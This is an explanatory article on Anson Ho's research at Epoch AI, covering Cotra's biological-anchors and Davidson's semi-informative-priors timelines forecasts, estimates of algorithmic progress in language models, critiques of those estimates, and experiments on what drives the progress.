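# Anson Ho's work at Epoch AI on algorithmic progress, compute limits and AI timelines

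## Who Anson Ho is and how he explained two AI timelines reports

Anson Ho is a senior researcher at Epoch AI, an institute that collects data on AI's growth and uses them to forecast where the technology is heading. He has a physics degree from the University of St Andrews and was one of Epoch AI's seven founding members when it launched in 2022. The institute's stated aim was to clarify when and how "transformative AI" will arrive, meaning AI that changes the world at least as much as the Industrial Revolution did. Ho's first pieces there included guides to two long reports on that question by Ajeya Cotra and Tom Davidson, both then at the grant-making foundation Open Philanthropy. He has since worked, usually with co-authors, on the speed of software improvement and the physical limits of computing. His 2026 publications also cover the revenues of Chinese AI companies and the income from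 Nvidia that US growth statistics miss.

### Compute and effective compute

An AI model's training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations used to train it, measured in FLOP, where one FLOP is one operation. Training PaLM, a large Google language model from 2022, took about 2.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP.

Algorithmic progress is a reduction in the compute needed to reach a fixed level of performance. For example, a laboratory might train a model with 10²⁴ FLOP, then a year later use better methods to reach the same performance with a quarter of that. In a February 2026 essay for Epoch AI, Ho prefers the name "software progress", because better training data may account for much of the reduction.

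If the laboratory also triples its compute, it can train a new model with 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Matching that model with the old methods would take four times as much compute, 1.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP. This larger figure is the new model's effective compute, which is its training compute multiplied by the efficiency gain from better software. Effective compute therefore grows twelvefold in the year, a factor of 3 from hardware times a factor of 4 from software.

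### Cotra's biological anchors

Cotra's *Forecasting TAI with Biological Anchors* (2020) is a draft of more than 200 pages. Ho suspected that few people had read all of it, although it had probably influenced many researchers. In May 2022, he wrote a guide for Epoch AI that lays out the argument in diagrams. Cotra asks when an AI project could first afford the computation to train a "transformative model", a single model whose many running copies would together change the world as much as the Industrial Revolution did. The answer is a soft upper limit on when transformative AI will arrive, because there may be cheaper routes than training one giant network.

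One reason to focus on compute is that people can count it, which is hard to do with ideas. There was also evidence that compute mattered most. Many successful network designs were decades old and became competitive only when researchers had more computing power. According to Ho's guide, training compute had grown about ten-billion-fold since 2010, while algorithmic efficiency had grown 44-fold since 2012.

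The forecast then estimates how much compute a transformative model would take with the methods of 2020, and in what year somebody could afford that much, given better methods, cheaper chips and bigger budgets.

For the first part, Cotra treats the human brain as proof that general intelligence is possible and asks how much computation it took to "train" one. The answer depends on whether you count only the few decades a brain spends learning or also the hundreds of millions of years of evolution that produced a brain able to learn that way. Cotra therefore uses six estimates, which she calls anchors, and gives each a weight.

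| Anchor | What it takes as the measure of training compute | Median FLOP | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | Computation in one human brain from birth to age 32 | 10²⁸ | 5% |
| Neural network, short horizon | A network that matches the brain, with feedback after 1 to 1,000 seconds | 10³² | 15% |
| Genome | A model with as many parameters as the human genome has bytes | 10³³ | 10% |
| Neural network, medium horizon | The same network, with feedback after 10³ to 10⁶ seconds | 3 × 10³⁴ | 30% |
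| Neural network, long horizon | The same network, with feedback after 10⁶ to 10⁹ seconds | 10³⁷ | 20% |
| Evolution | Computation in all nervous systems since the first neurons | 10⁴¹ | 10% |

The weights add up to 90%. Cotra kept the remaining 10% for the possibility that all six estimates are far too low.

The lifetime and evolution anchors are direct counts of computation. For evolution, Cotra assumes that about 10²¹ ancestors were alive at any moment, each with the computing power of a nematode worm. Her estimate is almost seventeen orders of magnitude above PaLM's training compute. For a single lifetime, Ho gives the raw count as about 10²⁷ FLOP. Cotra thought this was too low because machines are usually less efficient than their counterparts in nature, and because the figure would imply a substantial chance that the compute used for AlphaStar, DeepMind's StarCraft-playing system,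 was already enough for transformative AI. She raised the median to 10²⁸ FLOP and gave the anchor little weight.

The three neural network anchors, which carry 65% of the weight, start from the computation a brain does per "subjective second", the time a model takes to process as much data as a person handles in one second. For reading, that is three or four words. A model that runs on a thousand times the brain's computing power but reads a thousand times as fast does the same computation per subjective second as a person. Cotra assumes that a transformative model will match the brain on this measure and will have as many parameters (adjustable numbers) as today's networks have for that amount of computation. She then uses scaling laws, fitted formulas that predict a model's error from its size and the amount of its training data, to estimate how many training examples such a model needs.

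The last ingredient is the effective horizon length, which is how much data it takes to tell whether a small change to the model has made it better or worse. For a true-or-false question about a sentence, this might be the length of the sentence. For a task whose results show only after months, it would be far longer. Training compute is the computation per subjective second, times the number of examples, times the horizon. Nobody could measure the horizon, so Cotra used three bands: one second to about 17 minutes, 17 minutes to about 12 days, and 12 days to about 32 years. She called the horizon the largest source of uncertainty in the report. The medians of the three bands are five orders of magnitude apart.

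The genome anchor works the same way with a different parameter count. It uses only long horizons, because feedback on whether a genome is good is rare and slow. Cotra raised its estimate too, because current networks don't much resemble a genome.

For affordability she extrapolated three trends from 2025 to 2100:

- Algorithmic efficiency doubles every two to three years, up to a cap that depends on the anchor.
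- The price of computation halves every two and a half years or so, and levels off after a millionfold fall.
- Spending on the largest training run doubles every two years, up to 1% of the GDP of the largest economy. Cotra took the ceiling from past megaprojects such as the Manhattan Project.

Combining the two halves gives a probability of about 8% for transformative AI before 2030, 47% before 2050 and 78% before 2100. The median is 2052, which Cotra rounded to 2050 to avoid suggesting too much precision. She thought the model's probabilities were too high for early dates, because regulation or some other obstacle could get in the way, and too low for late dates, because researchers would probably have found other routes by then.

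Those probabilities are Cotra's. In the guide, Ho offered comments but no date of his own. His main worry was extrapolation. Epoch had recently found that OpenAI's *AI and Compute* analysis overstated the growth of training compute, and there was evidence that the trend was already breaking when OpenAI published the analysis. Ho therefore advised caution about extending such trends more than several years ahead. He also asked whether compute would still be the main bottleneck a decade later. He was less worried about the exact definition of transformative AI, because he suspected that Cotra would have used the same anchors for a somewhat different one.

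### How Cotra's inputs held up

Scott Alexander (2026), in *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, checked the inputs against what happened, with the help of a 2025 comparison by John Crox that used Epoch's data. Cotra had come close on spending and on the price of compute. She had left out the lengthening of training runs, which added some growth. The large miss was in algorithmic progress. She had assumed that efficiency would improve by about 30% a year, and Epoch's figure was 200%, a tripling. (The tripling is an estimate with wide error bars, and partly Ho's own work.)

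Cotra based her low rate mainly on a study of image classifiers by Hernandez and Brown, in which the compute needed to match a 2012 model halved every 16 months. She had written that she spent less time on this component than on any other. She lengthened the halving time, reasoning that researchers can aim directly at a narrow, well-defined benchmark but not at a transformative task. Keeping the 16 months would have given her about 70% a year, still well short of a tripling. Alexander's explanation is that measured progress differs by up to an order of magnitude between easy and hard tasks, and that matching a 2012 image classifier was easy. Ho thinks the worry about benchmarks justifies only a slight discount.

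Cotra's doubling times, with two and a half years for software, imply that effective compute grows about 2.5-fold a year, so each factor of ten takes about 2.6 years. Alexander puts the actual growth at 10.7-fold a year, or about one year per factor of ten. GPT-3, the leading language model of 2020, took about 10²³ FLOP to train, and the medium-horizon anchor is 3 × 10³⁴ FLOP, about eleven and a half factors of ten higher. By rough arithmetic, that gap would close around 2050 at Cotra's growth rate and around 2031 at Alexander's.

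This ignores her caps and the faster growth she expected before 2025, but it lands close to her median. It also lands close to the 2030 that Crox obtained when he put Epoch's numbers into a 2023 extension of Cotra's model by Davidson. (Alexander gives the growth that Cotra and Davidson expected as 3.6-fold. That is also his figure for the actual growth of physical compute alone, so he may have mixed up the two.)

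The year 2030 is itself a forecast. The data have tested the growth rates much more than the anchors. Alexander argues that the short-horizon anchor is ruled out because AI systems can already do tasks that take people hours, yet still fall short of general intelligence. He relies on measurements by METR, an organisation that tests AI systems. But METR measures how long a task takes a person, whereas Cotra's horizon concerns how much data a training signal needs. A model trained on quick feedback might still learn to do long tasks, which weakens his argument. His stronger argument is that the highest and lowest anchors roughly cancel. The forecast hardly changes if one keeps only a brain-sized network with a horizon of hours to days.

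Some early critics of Cotra's forecast were more accurate than others. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, distrusted the anchors and expected a new paradigm to make the calculation irrelevant. Alexander judged that no such paradigm had appeared by 2026, though Yudkowsky was right that Cotra's dates were too late. The blogger Nostalgebraist had complained that the elaborate model depended on one or two parameters. He mainly meant Moore's Law, and only briefly mentioned the algorithmic forecast, which had little research behind it. Marius Hobbhahn, one of Ho's co-founders at Epoch, guessed correctly that algorithms would improve faster than Cotra assumed. He also called the model overconfident because it used fixed values for its growth rates instead of distributions.

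Ho's own example in 2022 was a compute trend that was slower than reported, but the most important error was Cotra's underestimate of software progress. In his 2026 essay for Epoch AI, Ho agrees with Alexander that this error may have made her median of around 2050 more than a decade too late. He adds that her most recent estimate is probably in the 2030s.

### Davidson's semi-informative priors

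Cotra's method depends on what one knows about AI. In *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines*, Davidson (2021) tries to do without most of that knowledge. Davidson imagines someone who went into isolation in 1956, the year of the Dartmouth conference that founded the field. Each year this person hears only how much time, labour and compute have gone into AI research, and that nobody has yet built artificial general intelligence (AGI), defined as programs that can do virtually any cognitive task as well as any human, at no greater cost. Davidson asks what probability this person should give to AGI by 2036.

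Epoch AI published *Grokking “Semi-informative priors over AI timelines”*, Ho's guide to the report, in June 2022. The guide begins with the simplest answer, Laplace's rule of succession. The rule treats each year as a trial with a fixed but unknown chance of success. Estimating that chance from past successes alone gives zero, which is absurd for something nobody has yet invented. The rule therefore adds one imaginary success and one imaginary failure to the record, so after n failures the chance of success next year is 1/(n + 2).

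Applied to AGI, the rule gives about a 20% chance of it arriving by 2036. But it also implies that the people at Dartmouth should have given AGI a 50% chance of arriving within a year and a 91% chance within ten years. Without any new evidence, changing the length of a trial from a year to a month raises the ten-year figure to 99%.

Davidson repairs this by choosing the chance of success on the first trial separately. If that chance is 1/N, then after n failures the chance on the next trial is

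1/(N + n/v)

where v is the number of "virtual successes", which sets how fast failure wears down the initial belief. Ho illustrates this with a first chance of 1/100 followed by 100 failures. With one virtual success the chance drops to 1/200. With ten it drops only to 1/110. Davidson mostly uses one.

His central case has a first-trial probability of 1/300 and yearly trials from 1956. By the end of 2020 there have been 64 failures, so the chance for 2021 is 1/(300 + 64), or 1/364. If that year fails too, the next has a chance of 1/365, and so on to 1/379 in 2036. The probability that all sixteen years fail is

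363/364 × 364/365 × … × 378/379 = 363/379 ≈ 0.958

which leaves about 4% for AGI by 2036. (The guide gives 4% as the first-trial probability itself. This is a slip.)

Davidson arrived at 1/300 by looking at how long comparable achievements had taken. One comparison group was ambitious technologies that a serious scientific field set out to build, for which he lists eleven examples with a median completion time of 75 years. Another was inventions that transformed work and society. He settled on a range from 1/1000 to 1/100, but called all the arguments for it fairly weak. A value of 1/300 means believing, in 1956, that AGI had a 50% chance of arriving within 299 years.

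A trial can be a calendar year, a 1% increase in the total researcher-years spent on AI so far, or a 1% increase in the compute used for the largest system. Under the compute definition, a tenfold increase counts as about 231 trials, so a decade of rapid growth includes a great many. The central estimate of the probability of AGI by 2036 rises from 4% with calendar years to 8% with researcher-years and 15% with compute. Davidson gives each definition a weight of 30% and reserves 10% for the possibility that AGI is impossible. His overall estimate is 8% by 2036 (1% to 18% with other inputs he finds plausible) and 20% by 2100.

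That 20% conflicts less with Cotra's 78% than it seems to, because Cotra and Davidson forecast slightly different things and Davidson deliberately leaves out the evidence Cotra uses. In the Epoch AI guide, Ho concludes only that AGI this century is at least plausible and that the failure to build it so far is weak evidence against its arrival by 2036. The arithmetic supports his second point, since 64 years of failure lower the yearly chance only from 1/300 to 1/364 in the central case. A very low probability of AGI by 2036 therefore has to come from a belief about how hard AGI looked before anyone tried to build it.

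Some readers rejected the whole set-up. One objected that a "first trial" is not a clearly defined event and has no sensible probability, least of all one that bears on every later trial. This reader argued that ancient Greek inventors would have had no chance of making an electric light bulb, however many of them tried. Success became possible only once the materials and theory existed, and then it came to look almost inevitable. Another reader replied that Edison tested thousands of filament materials, each with about the same chance of working. The first reader answered that those tests came in a short period at the end of a long history, and that a constant chance may fairly describe only that period.

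Davidson had conceded from the start that a constant chance is unrealistic. As a check, he built models in which researchers must complete several steps in sequence, so that the chance of success starts very low, climbs to a peak and then declines. After a few decades, the yearly chances in these models were within a factor of two of those in his simple model, because someone who does not know how many steps remain must allow for the possibility that only one does. He argues that his results come from the inputs he chose and hardly at all from the assumption of identical trials.

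That is a fair answer to the complaint about a constant chance. It does little to address the complaint about the first trial, because it makes the result depend even more on the number that the objector thinks is meaningless. On that point, Davidson argues only that several weak comparisons may together narrow the range, and he says a reasonable person could differ from his figures by a factor of three or more.

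The method's other drawback is that it leaves out evidence about how close AI systems are to AGI. Davidson warned in 2021 that his near-term probabilities were too high, because the best systems then were nowhere near AGI. By 2026 the same kind of evidence suggested they were too low, and the forecasts that Alexander describes as current ran from the late 2020s to the 2040s. The yearly version of the model doesn't take this change into account. Six more years without AGI would only lower the next year's chance from 1 in 364 to 1 in 370.

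## Estimates of algorithmic progress from the records of past models

Cotra's largest error was about the speed of software improvement, which Ho has since tried several times to measure. In *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models*, Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024) asked how much of the improvement in language models between 2012 and 2023 came from better methods and how much from larger models and more data. These contributions are hard to separate because methods improved while models and datasets grew, so a newer model is usually also a bigger one.

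### How the 2024 paper works

The paper measures performance by perplexity, which is how badly a model predicts text. A perplexity of 20 means that the model's prediction of the next word is, on average, as uncertain as a choice among 20 equally likely words. The loss is the logarithm of perplexity, and lower values of both mean better predictions.

Ho and his co-authors gathered more than 400 models from about 200 papers and ran 25 evaluations themselves. For 231 of the models, they had all the data they needed: publication date, number of parameters, amount of training data, and perplexity on one of three standard text collections (two drawn from Wikipedia, plus the older Penn Treebank). They kept at most three models from each paper so that a few papers wouldn't dominate.

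They then took the scaling law from DeepMind's 2022 Chinchilla paper and added the passage of time:

L = E + A/(N′)ᵅ + B/(D′)ᵝ

N′ = N × exp(g(Y − Y₀))

D′ = D × exp(h(Y − Y₀))

L is the loss, N the number of parameters, D the amount of training data, Y the publication year and Y₀ a fixed reference year. E is the loss that would remain however large the model, because text is partly unpredictable. A and B set how much loss comes from the finite size of the model and data, and α and β set how fast that loss shrinks as each grows. N′ and D′ are the "effective" parameters and data. If g is positive, a 2022 model performs as though it had more parameters than a 2015 model of the same size.

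Training compute is roughly 6 × N × D, so better software makes effective compute grow at the rate g + h and double every ln 2/(g + h) years. The paper's fitted coefficients imply a g of about 0.06 and an h of about 0.9, which gives a doubling time of 8.7 months. The published median is 8.4 months, with a 95% interval of 4.5 to 14.3 months. The compute needed to reach a given perplexity therefore halved about every eight months, so it fell by a factor of 2^(12/8), or about 2.8, each year. People usually round this to three.

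The team chose this form of the law from about 90 variants. To compare them, they left one model out, fitted the formula to the rest, predicted the missing model's loss, and repeated this for every model. The chosen variant lets A and B differ between the three text collections, uses the same rate of progress for all of them, and drops E, which the team could not estimate precisely from the data. Its prediction error was 0.0486. The variant with the lowest error, 0.0485, had two more parameters and a separate rate for each collection.

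Variants in which α and β change over time did almost as well. If one of these is right, the gain from better software depends on how much compute a model uses. Hans Gundlach and co-authors later investigated this possibility in training experiments.

The estimate of the overall rate is more reliable than the separate estimates of g and h. Neither yearly term is statistically significantly different from zero. When one comes out high in a refit, the other comes out low, and only their combined effect is stable. This uncertainty limits what can be concluded from h being so much larger than g, which would suggest, taken at face value, that nearly all the progress came from using data more efficiently. The formula also cannot distinguish better use of data from better data.

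As a rough check, the team looked for later models that matched an earlier one with less compute. The compute needed to match GPT-2's performance halved every 5.9 months, compared with 6.9 months for Gopher and 14.9 months for Megatron-LM. The main result falls within this range, though the estimate varies by a factor of 2.5 depending on the reference model.

### Scaling against software

If the estimated rate held from 2014 to 2023, better software had the same effect as about 22,000 times more compute. Physical compute grew about a million-fold in the same years, so hardware and spending account for slightly under two-thirds of the growth in effective compute on a logarithmic scale. No pair of models in the data shows a software gain close to 22,000-fold, and Ho and his co-authors warn that some innovations may help only large or only small models.

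They also used Shapley values, a method from game theory, to split the improvement in perplexity itself between scaling and algorithms. The method averages each factor's contribution over every possible order of adding the factors. Scaling accounts for 60–95% of the gains and algorithms for 5–40%, depending on the two models compared. Scaling's share is 81% between a 2012 recurrent network and GPT-3, and 95% between a 2018 transformer and GPT-2, which came out a year later.

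Software's share shrank in the later comparisons, which the paper attributes to developers increasing compute faster from around 2018. The smaller share doesn't show that software progress slowed, and when the team allowed the rate of progress to change in a given year, they found no clear slowdown after any of the years they tried.

According to the preprint, the transformer reduces the compute needed by an estimated factor of 7.2 (95% interval 3.3 to 45.7), equivalent to almost two years of ordinary progress. Google researchers introduced this network design in 2017, and nearly all language models now use it.

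The other innovation whose effect the team estimated separately is Chinchilla scaling, a rule for dividing a compute budget between model size and training data. The earlier rule had favoured models that were too large for the amount of text they were trained on. The team compared the two rules directly, without using their fitted formula, and found that Chinchilla scaling reduced the compute needed by a factor of 1.75 for a model the size of GPT-2 and by a factor of four for one the size of PaLM. In a plain-language summary, Epoch AI equates this with 8 to 16 months of progress.

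### How wide the uncertainty is

The preprint reports a range of about 5 to 14 months. Ho and his co-authors published a later version, *Algorithmic progress in language models*, at the machine-learning conference NeurIPS in 2024. It reports a wider range of 2 to 22 months, even at a lower confidence level. The table gives the estimates behind these ranges, with the halving times converted into yearly factors.

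| Version and method | Halving time in months | Interval in months | Yearly factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preprint, preferred variant | 8.4 | 4.5–14.3 (95%) | 2.7 (1.8–6.3) |
| Preprint, ten best variants pooled | 7.8 | 1.5–17.6 (95%) | 2.9 (1.6–256) |
| NeurIPS, preferred variant | 6.1 | 3.3–11.3 (90%) | 3.9 (2.1–12) |
| NeurIPS, all plotted variants pooled | 7.5 | 1.7–22.5 (90% in the abstract, 95% in the text) | 3.0 (1.4–133) |

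Much of the apparent widening arises because the preprint's abstract reports the estimate from the preferred variant, while the NeurIPS abstract reports the pooled estimate. The pooled interval was already very wide in the preprint. The wider range better reflects the uncertainty, because the data barely favour one variant over another.

In his February 2026 essay for Epoch AI, Ho gives the range as 1.5 to 64 times a year. This is the NeurIPS range in different units, not another increase. Halving every 22 months is a factor of about 1.5 a year, and halving every 2 months is a factor of 64. The upper figure is sensitive to rounding, and would be 133 if the 1.7 months had not been rounded to 2. The NeurIPS paper advises scepticism about such fast rates.

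### Whitfill's objection

All these intervals assume that the formula is roughly correct in form. Whitfill (2025) disputes that assumption in *Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress*. In the formula, software quality depends only on the date, so all laboratories have equally good methods in a given year. In reality, some laboratories are ahead of others, and each presumably has some idea of how good its methods are when it decides how much data and compute to use.

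If the laboratories with the best methods also use the most data, the fit attributes to data gains that came from methods, and so underestimates progress. The bias can also go the other way. In Whitfill's hypothetical example, Anthropic's methods are so much better than xAI's that Anthropic can release the leading model with a modest amount of data and has little reason to use more. The fit then underestimates the effect of data and overestimates progress.

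Whitfill proves that the direction of the error depends on the correlation between data and hidden quality, and he simulates the size of the error using the dates and dataset sizes from the 2024 paper. With true progress set at 45% a year, a correlation of 0.5 lowers the estimate to 16.5%, and a correlation of −0.5 raises it to 93%. He cautions that these figures depend on how much the simulated laboratories differ.

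The 2024 paper's estimate of the rate of progress may be too high, because its value for β is about 0.04, while controlled experiments that keep the methods fixed give about 0.37. The estimated rate has β in the denominator, so if β is nine times too small, the rate is nine times too fast. Dividing the exponential growth rate by nine would lengthen the halving time from eight months to six years, and the compute needed would fall by a factor of only about 1.12 a year instead of 2.8.

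Whitfill calls the calculation a first pass, and bias may not explain the whole gap. About 80% of the models with known compute lie in a range where competing scaling laws have similar slopes, so Ho and colleagues could have estimated a low β without any selection effect. A rate of 12% a year is also hard to reconcile with direct comparisons. The 2024 paper cites Hernandez and Brown's finding that a 2017 transformer matched a 2014 translation model with 61 times less compute. At 12% a year, that gain would have taken about 36 years. The comparison covers a single task and a famous success, but it suggests that the full ninefold correction is too large.

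In the 2026 essay, Ho calls the critique "potentially quite a devastating rebuttal". He still thinks software improves several-fold a year, partly because different methods give similar answers. I would not give that agreement much weight, because the methods all use records of models whose developers chose how much compute to use, which is the problem Whitfill describes.

Ho also supports this with a direct comparison between GPT-3 and OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b, from 2025. The newer model used about as much training compute but does far better on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, which works out to a two- to fivefold gain per year. Ho adds in a note that Whitfill also found a bug in the 2024 paper's code, which changed the numbers very little.

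### Estimates from combined benchmarks

Benchmarks, the standard tests of AI ability, are closer than perplexity to what people want a model to do, but most of them become too easy within a year or two. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) addresses this by combining many short-lived benchmarks into one scale, using 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks. The method gives each model a capability number and each benchmark a difficulty number. A model's expected score rises along an S-shaped curve as its capability increases relative to the benchmark's difficulty, and is 50% when the two are equal. This makes it possible to compare models that never took the same test.

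To get from capability to software progress, the paper assumes that

C = k ln F + b

where C is capability, F is training compute, k is the gain in capability from more compute, and b is the quality of the software. If b rises by Δb in a year, the compute needed for a given capability falls by a factor of exp(Δb/k). The value of k has to come from models that share the same methods and data and differ only in compute. The team had three such families, all versions of Meta's Llama, with four models in each. Their average k is 0.168, and b rose by 0.297 a year among the most capable models, so the yearly factor is exp(0.297/0.168), or about 6.

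That number is uncertain because it comes from only twelve models. Llama 2 alone gives a factor of 4 and Llama 3.1 alone gives 20, and the intervals across the three families run from 1 to 50. Estimating k from every model with known compute gives only 2.7, or 3.5 if one follows the models with the best software instead of the most capable ones. The authors expect this approach to give too low an estimate, because it counts some of the gains from software as gains from compute.

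Two further methods gave higher estimates. The first looks for later models that reach the same capability with less compute. Its median estimate is a 10-fold gain per year, with results ranging from 2-fold to 400-fold. The second is an ordinary regression of capability on compute and date. It gives a 20-fold gain per year (95% interval 7 to 40), but the effects of compute and date are hard to separate because the two rose together. The first method can be badly wrong over short periods. For example, GPT-5 came out about a month after xAI's Grok 4, performed about as well and used around a fifth of the compute. Extending that fivefold monthly gain over a year would imply a gain of 5¹², or about 244 million-fold.

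Benchmarks also capture some of the gains from post-training, the work done on a model after it has learned to predict text. The 2024 paper deliberately left these gains out. The largest recent one came from reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. Ho and Arden Berg's *Quantifying the algorithmic improvement from reasoning models*, published by Epoch AI in August 2025, estimates that OpenAI's GPT-4o would have needed roughly ten times as much pre-training compute to match o1, an early reasoning model, on three tests of science and mathematics. That is about as large as the gain from the transformer, but it is a single step measured on tests that suit reasoning models, so it is weak evidence about the yearly rate of progress.

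### Ho's estimate of ten times a year

In February 2026, Ho's best guess was that software progress was about 10x a year, with an 80% interval of 2x to 50x. He said he might give a different number on another day. His estimate is a personal judgement about all training, including post-training, while the 2024 figure of about 3x a year covers only pre-training. The difference between the two figures is therefore not in itself evidence that progress sped up.

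Ho's tenfold estimate doesn't come from a formula, but it is close to the product of a threefold gain from pre-training and a threefold gain from post-training, which is the rate Anthropic once gave in a safety policy. Anthropic gave no reasoning for its figure, and Ho does not take it seriously as a measurement.

### Comparison with later data

The 2024 paper said that progress might slow as researchers used up the easy ideas, or speed up as investment grew, but it made no forecast that later data could prove wrong. Later data can still show whether similar rates appear in newer models and with other measures.

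Aaron Scher's estimates are much higher. In MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), he uses models from 2023 to 2025 to track the least training compute anyone had needed to reach a given score on an index of benchmarks. He fits a trend line to each score. The median line falls 16-fold a year, and the weighted average is about 60-fold. One line that falls 30,000-fold a year raises the average a lot. One critic suspected that inefficient models such as Grok 3 inflated the results. When Scher removed Grok 3 and the largest Llama 3.1 model, the median stayed at 16 and the average dropped to 44. His overall guess is 20-fold a year, with an 80% interval of 2 to 200.

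Scher's method separates software from the compute used to train each model, but it leaves out the compute behind any larger model whose outputs served as training data. This makes the smaller model look more efficient than it is. Scher says he measures catching up, meaning how fast the compute needed to reproduce a known ability falls. A laboratory at the frontier has no stronger model to copy, so its rate of progress could be much lower.

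Price data give a lower estimate. Gundlach and co-authors, in *The Price of Progress* (2025), found that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score fell by a factor of 5 to 10 a year. That fall reflects cheaper hardware and competition between sellers as well as better software. To isolate the software, they looked only at open models, which many companies can offer, and divided out the fall in hardware prices, which left a fall of about threefold a year. This matches the 2024 rate, but it concerns the cost of running models. A developer can make a model cheaper to run by training a small one for longer, which saves nothing on training.

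The closest later equivalent to the 2024 data is a record of pre-training loss that OpenAI released in November 2026. It covers 13 models since GPT-3.5, all tested on the same hidden sample of OpenAI's own code. Pachocki published it in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026), hoping that developers would adopt perplexity as a shared measure for safety standards. Two days later, Cotra and Tom Cunningham analysed the record for METR with Denain, one of Ho's co-authors on the benchmark paper. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (2026), they fitted two straight lines to it. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year afterwards, some seven times faster. Perplexity fell by about 2% a year in the first period and about 14% a year in the second.

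The fit relates loss only to release date, so it does not separate better software from more compute, which would also lower the loss. There is some reason to think it did. In *gw's Shortform*, the commenter gw (2026) notes that OpenAI had reportedly failed to scale up pre-training for two years, and that its president, Greg Brockman, described the model released around the bend in the curve as two years of research arriving at once. On this account, much of the acceleration came from clearing a backlog, followed by several delayed increases in compute. gw treats this as the default explanation but does not claim to have proved it. Knowing the training compute for each of the 13 models would help greatly in settling the question.

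Loss also doesn't reflect anything that happens after pre-training, as Kaplan (2026) noted in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* when he published Anthropic's own curve in December. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-4o and its reasoning model o3 had about the same pre-training loss but capability scores of 127 and 149. The 2024 method would have recorded almost no progress between them.

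## Experiments and essays on the causes and future speed of AI progress

The 22,000-fold gain in Ho's 2024 paper combines the effects of all improvements in methods, and the formula behind it cannot be used to identify which inventions produced it. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025), Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues tried to identify them by training small models with and without each invention. Neil Thompson worked on both papers.

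### How much the experiments explain

The team started with a small modern transformer and changed one component at a time, such as the optimizer (the rule for adjusting the network's parameters) or the way the network keeps track of word order. They measured how much compute each version needed to reach the same loss. Most changes altered the compute needed by less than a factor of two. They also compared the modern transformer with an LSTM, the type of recurrent network that was standard before 2017. The separate gains multiply to a 21.7-fold improvement over the LSTM, but the measured improvement was only 7.9-fold.

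Some innovations were too hard to test this way, so the team took estimates from other papers. Mixture-of-experts models, which use only part of the network for each word, contribute a factor of about 2. Better datasets contribute about 3, and better ways of splitting text into units about 1.6. Combined with the innovations the team tested, these account for a gain of about 76-fold, which leaves a factor of 290 unexplained.

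The team then trained transformers and LSTMs of many sizes and found that the transformer's advantage grew with model size. In an earlier version of the results, which Ho discusses, a transformer trained with 10¹⁵ FLOP matched an LSTM trained with 6.3 times as much compute. At 3 × 10¹⁶ FLOP, the factor was 26. The current version gives factors of 7.9 and 29. The transformer is therefore a scale-dependent innovation, meaning that its efficiency gain grows with training compute. A change that halved the compute needed at every size would be scale-independent.

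The fitted curves have the form

L − 1.9 = A × C^(−α)

where L is the loss, C is training compute and 1.9 is the loss that no model can remove. The exponent α is 0.093 for the modern transformer and 0.067 for the LSTM. With those exponents, every tenfold increase in the transformer's compute multiplies its advantage by about 2.4. A transformer with 2017-style components has an exponent of 0.089, so the later refinements seem to have changed the slope very little.

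The Chinchilla rule for dividing up compute also matters more for larger models. Extrapolating to the compute of a notable 2023 model gives a 352-fold efficiency gain from the switch from LSTMs to transformers, 3.7-fold from the Chinchilla rule and 2.6-fold from everything else. These multiply to about 3,360-fold, and the first two, which depend on scale, make up 88% of the total on a logarithmic scale.

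Gundlach and colleagues calculate that their results still fall short of Ho's estimate by a factor of 6.5, but the gap is probably larger. They treat his 22,000-fold gain as covering 2012 to 2023, whereas Ho and his co-authors calculated it from 2014. At Ho's rate of about 2.8-fold a year, the gain over the full eleven years would be roughly 90,000-fold, nearly 30 times what the experiments account for.

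If the extrapolation is right, small developers saw much less progress than large ones. At 10¹⁶ FLOP the total gain might be only 20-fold. The measured rate also depends on the baseline. Gundlach and colleagues consider a series of ever larger mixture-of-experts transformers, all using the same methods. Their efficiency appears to grow by 63% a year when compared with LSTMs, but not at all when compared with ordinary transformers. A February 2026 blog post, *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, concludes from this that the eight-month halving time is mostly an artefact of Ho's method, which keeps attributing new progress to the transformer, invented in 2017.

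That conclusion depends heavily on the extrapolation, and Ho is wary of it. In his February 2026 essay for Epoch AI, he points out that the experiments used at most 10¹⁸ FLOP, and less than 10¹⁷ for the LSTMs, while the conclusions extend to 10²³, five orders of magnitude further. The way efficiency depends on scale might change over that range. Ho got the impression from talking to Gundlach that the team had little compute. The final runs took three days on eight graphics processors.

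The paper's own checks support his caution. Changing the difference between the two exponents by 25% in either direction, while keeping the measured loss at 10¹⁶ FLOP, gives totals from 485-fold to 35,860-fold. The total was 6,930-fold, about twice the current one, in the version that Gundlach and colleagues presented at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026. Little research has examined how best to scale LSTMs, so better settings might also narrow the gap. The two scale-dependent steps still account for most of the progress in all these variants, so the finding about causes is more robust than the total.

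### Better data

Ho had another reason to doubt that new algorithms explain his estimate of tenfold yearly gains. GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3 came out almost six years apart, so gains at that rate would make DeepSeek-V3's methods about a million times as efficient as GPT-2's, yet the two networks don't look that different.

The AI researcher Beren Millidge thinks most of the difference comes from data. Developers once trained on barely filtered web pages. They now use heavily processed and often synthetic text that resembles the tasks they want a model to do. Millidge's example is Qwen3, which has almost the same design as Meta's older Llama 2 but performs far better. He argues mainly from experience in the field. Ho adds that OpenAI and Anthropic spend billions on data, and that a small model can learn from a large one very cheaply. DistilBERT, an early case, kept 97% of its teacher's abilities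 for 3% of the training compute. (That excludes the cost of training the teacher.)

Patel and Han (2026) tested the idea directly in *Pretraining progress is mostly data*. They chose a public model recipe and a public dataset for each stage of progress from 2019 to 2025, trained models from scratch on the combinations with up to 10¹⁹ FLOP, and scored them on ten fairly easy benchmarks. Newer data reduced the compute needed by a factor of 12.0, and newer model recipes reduced it by a factor of 3.7.

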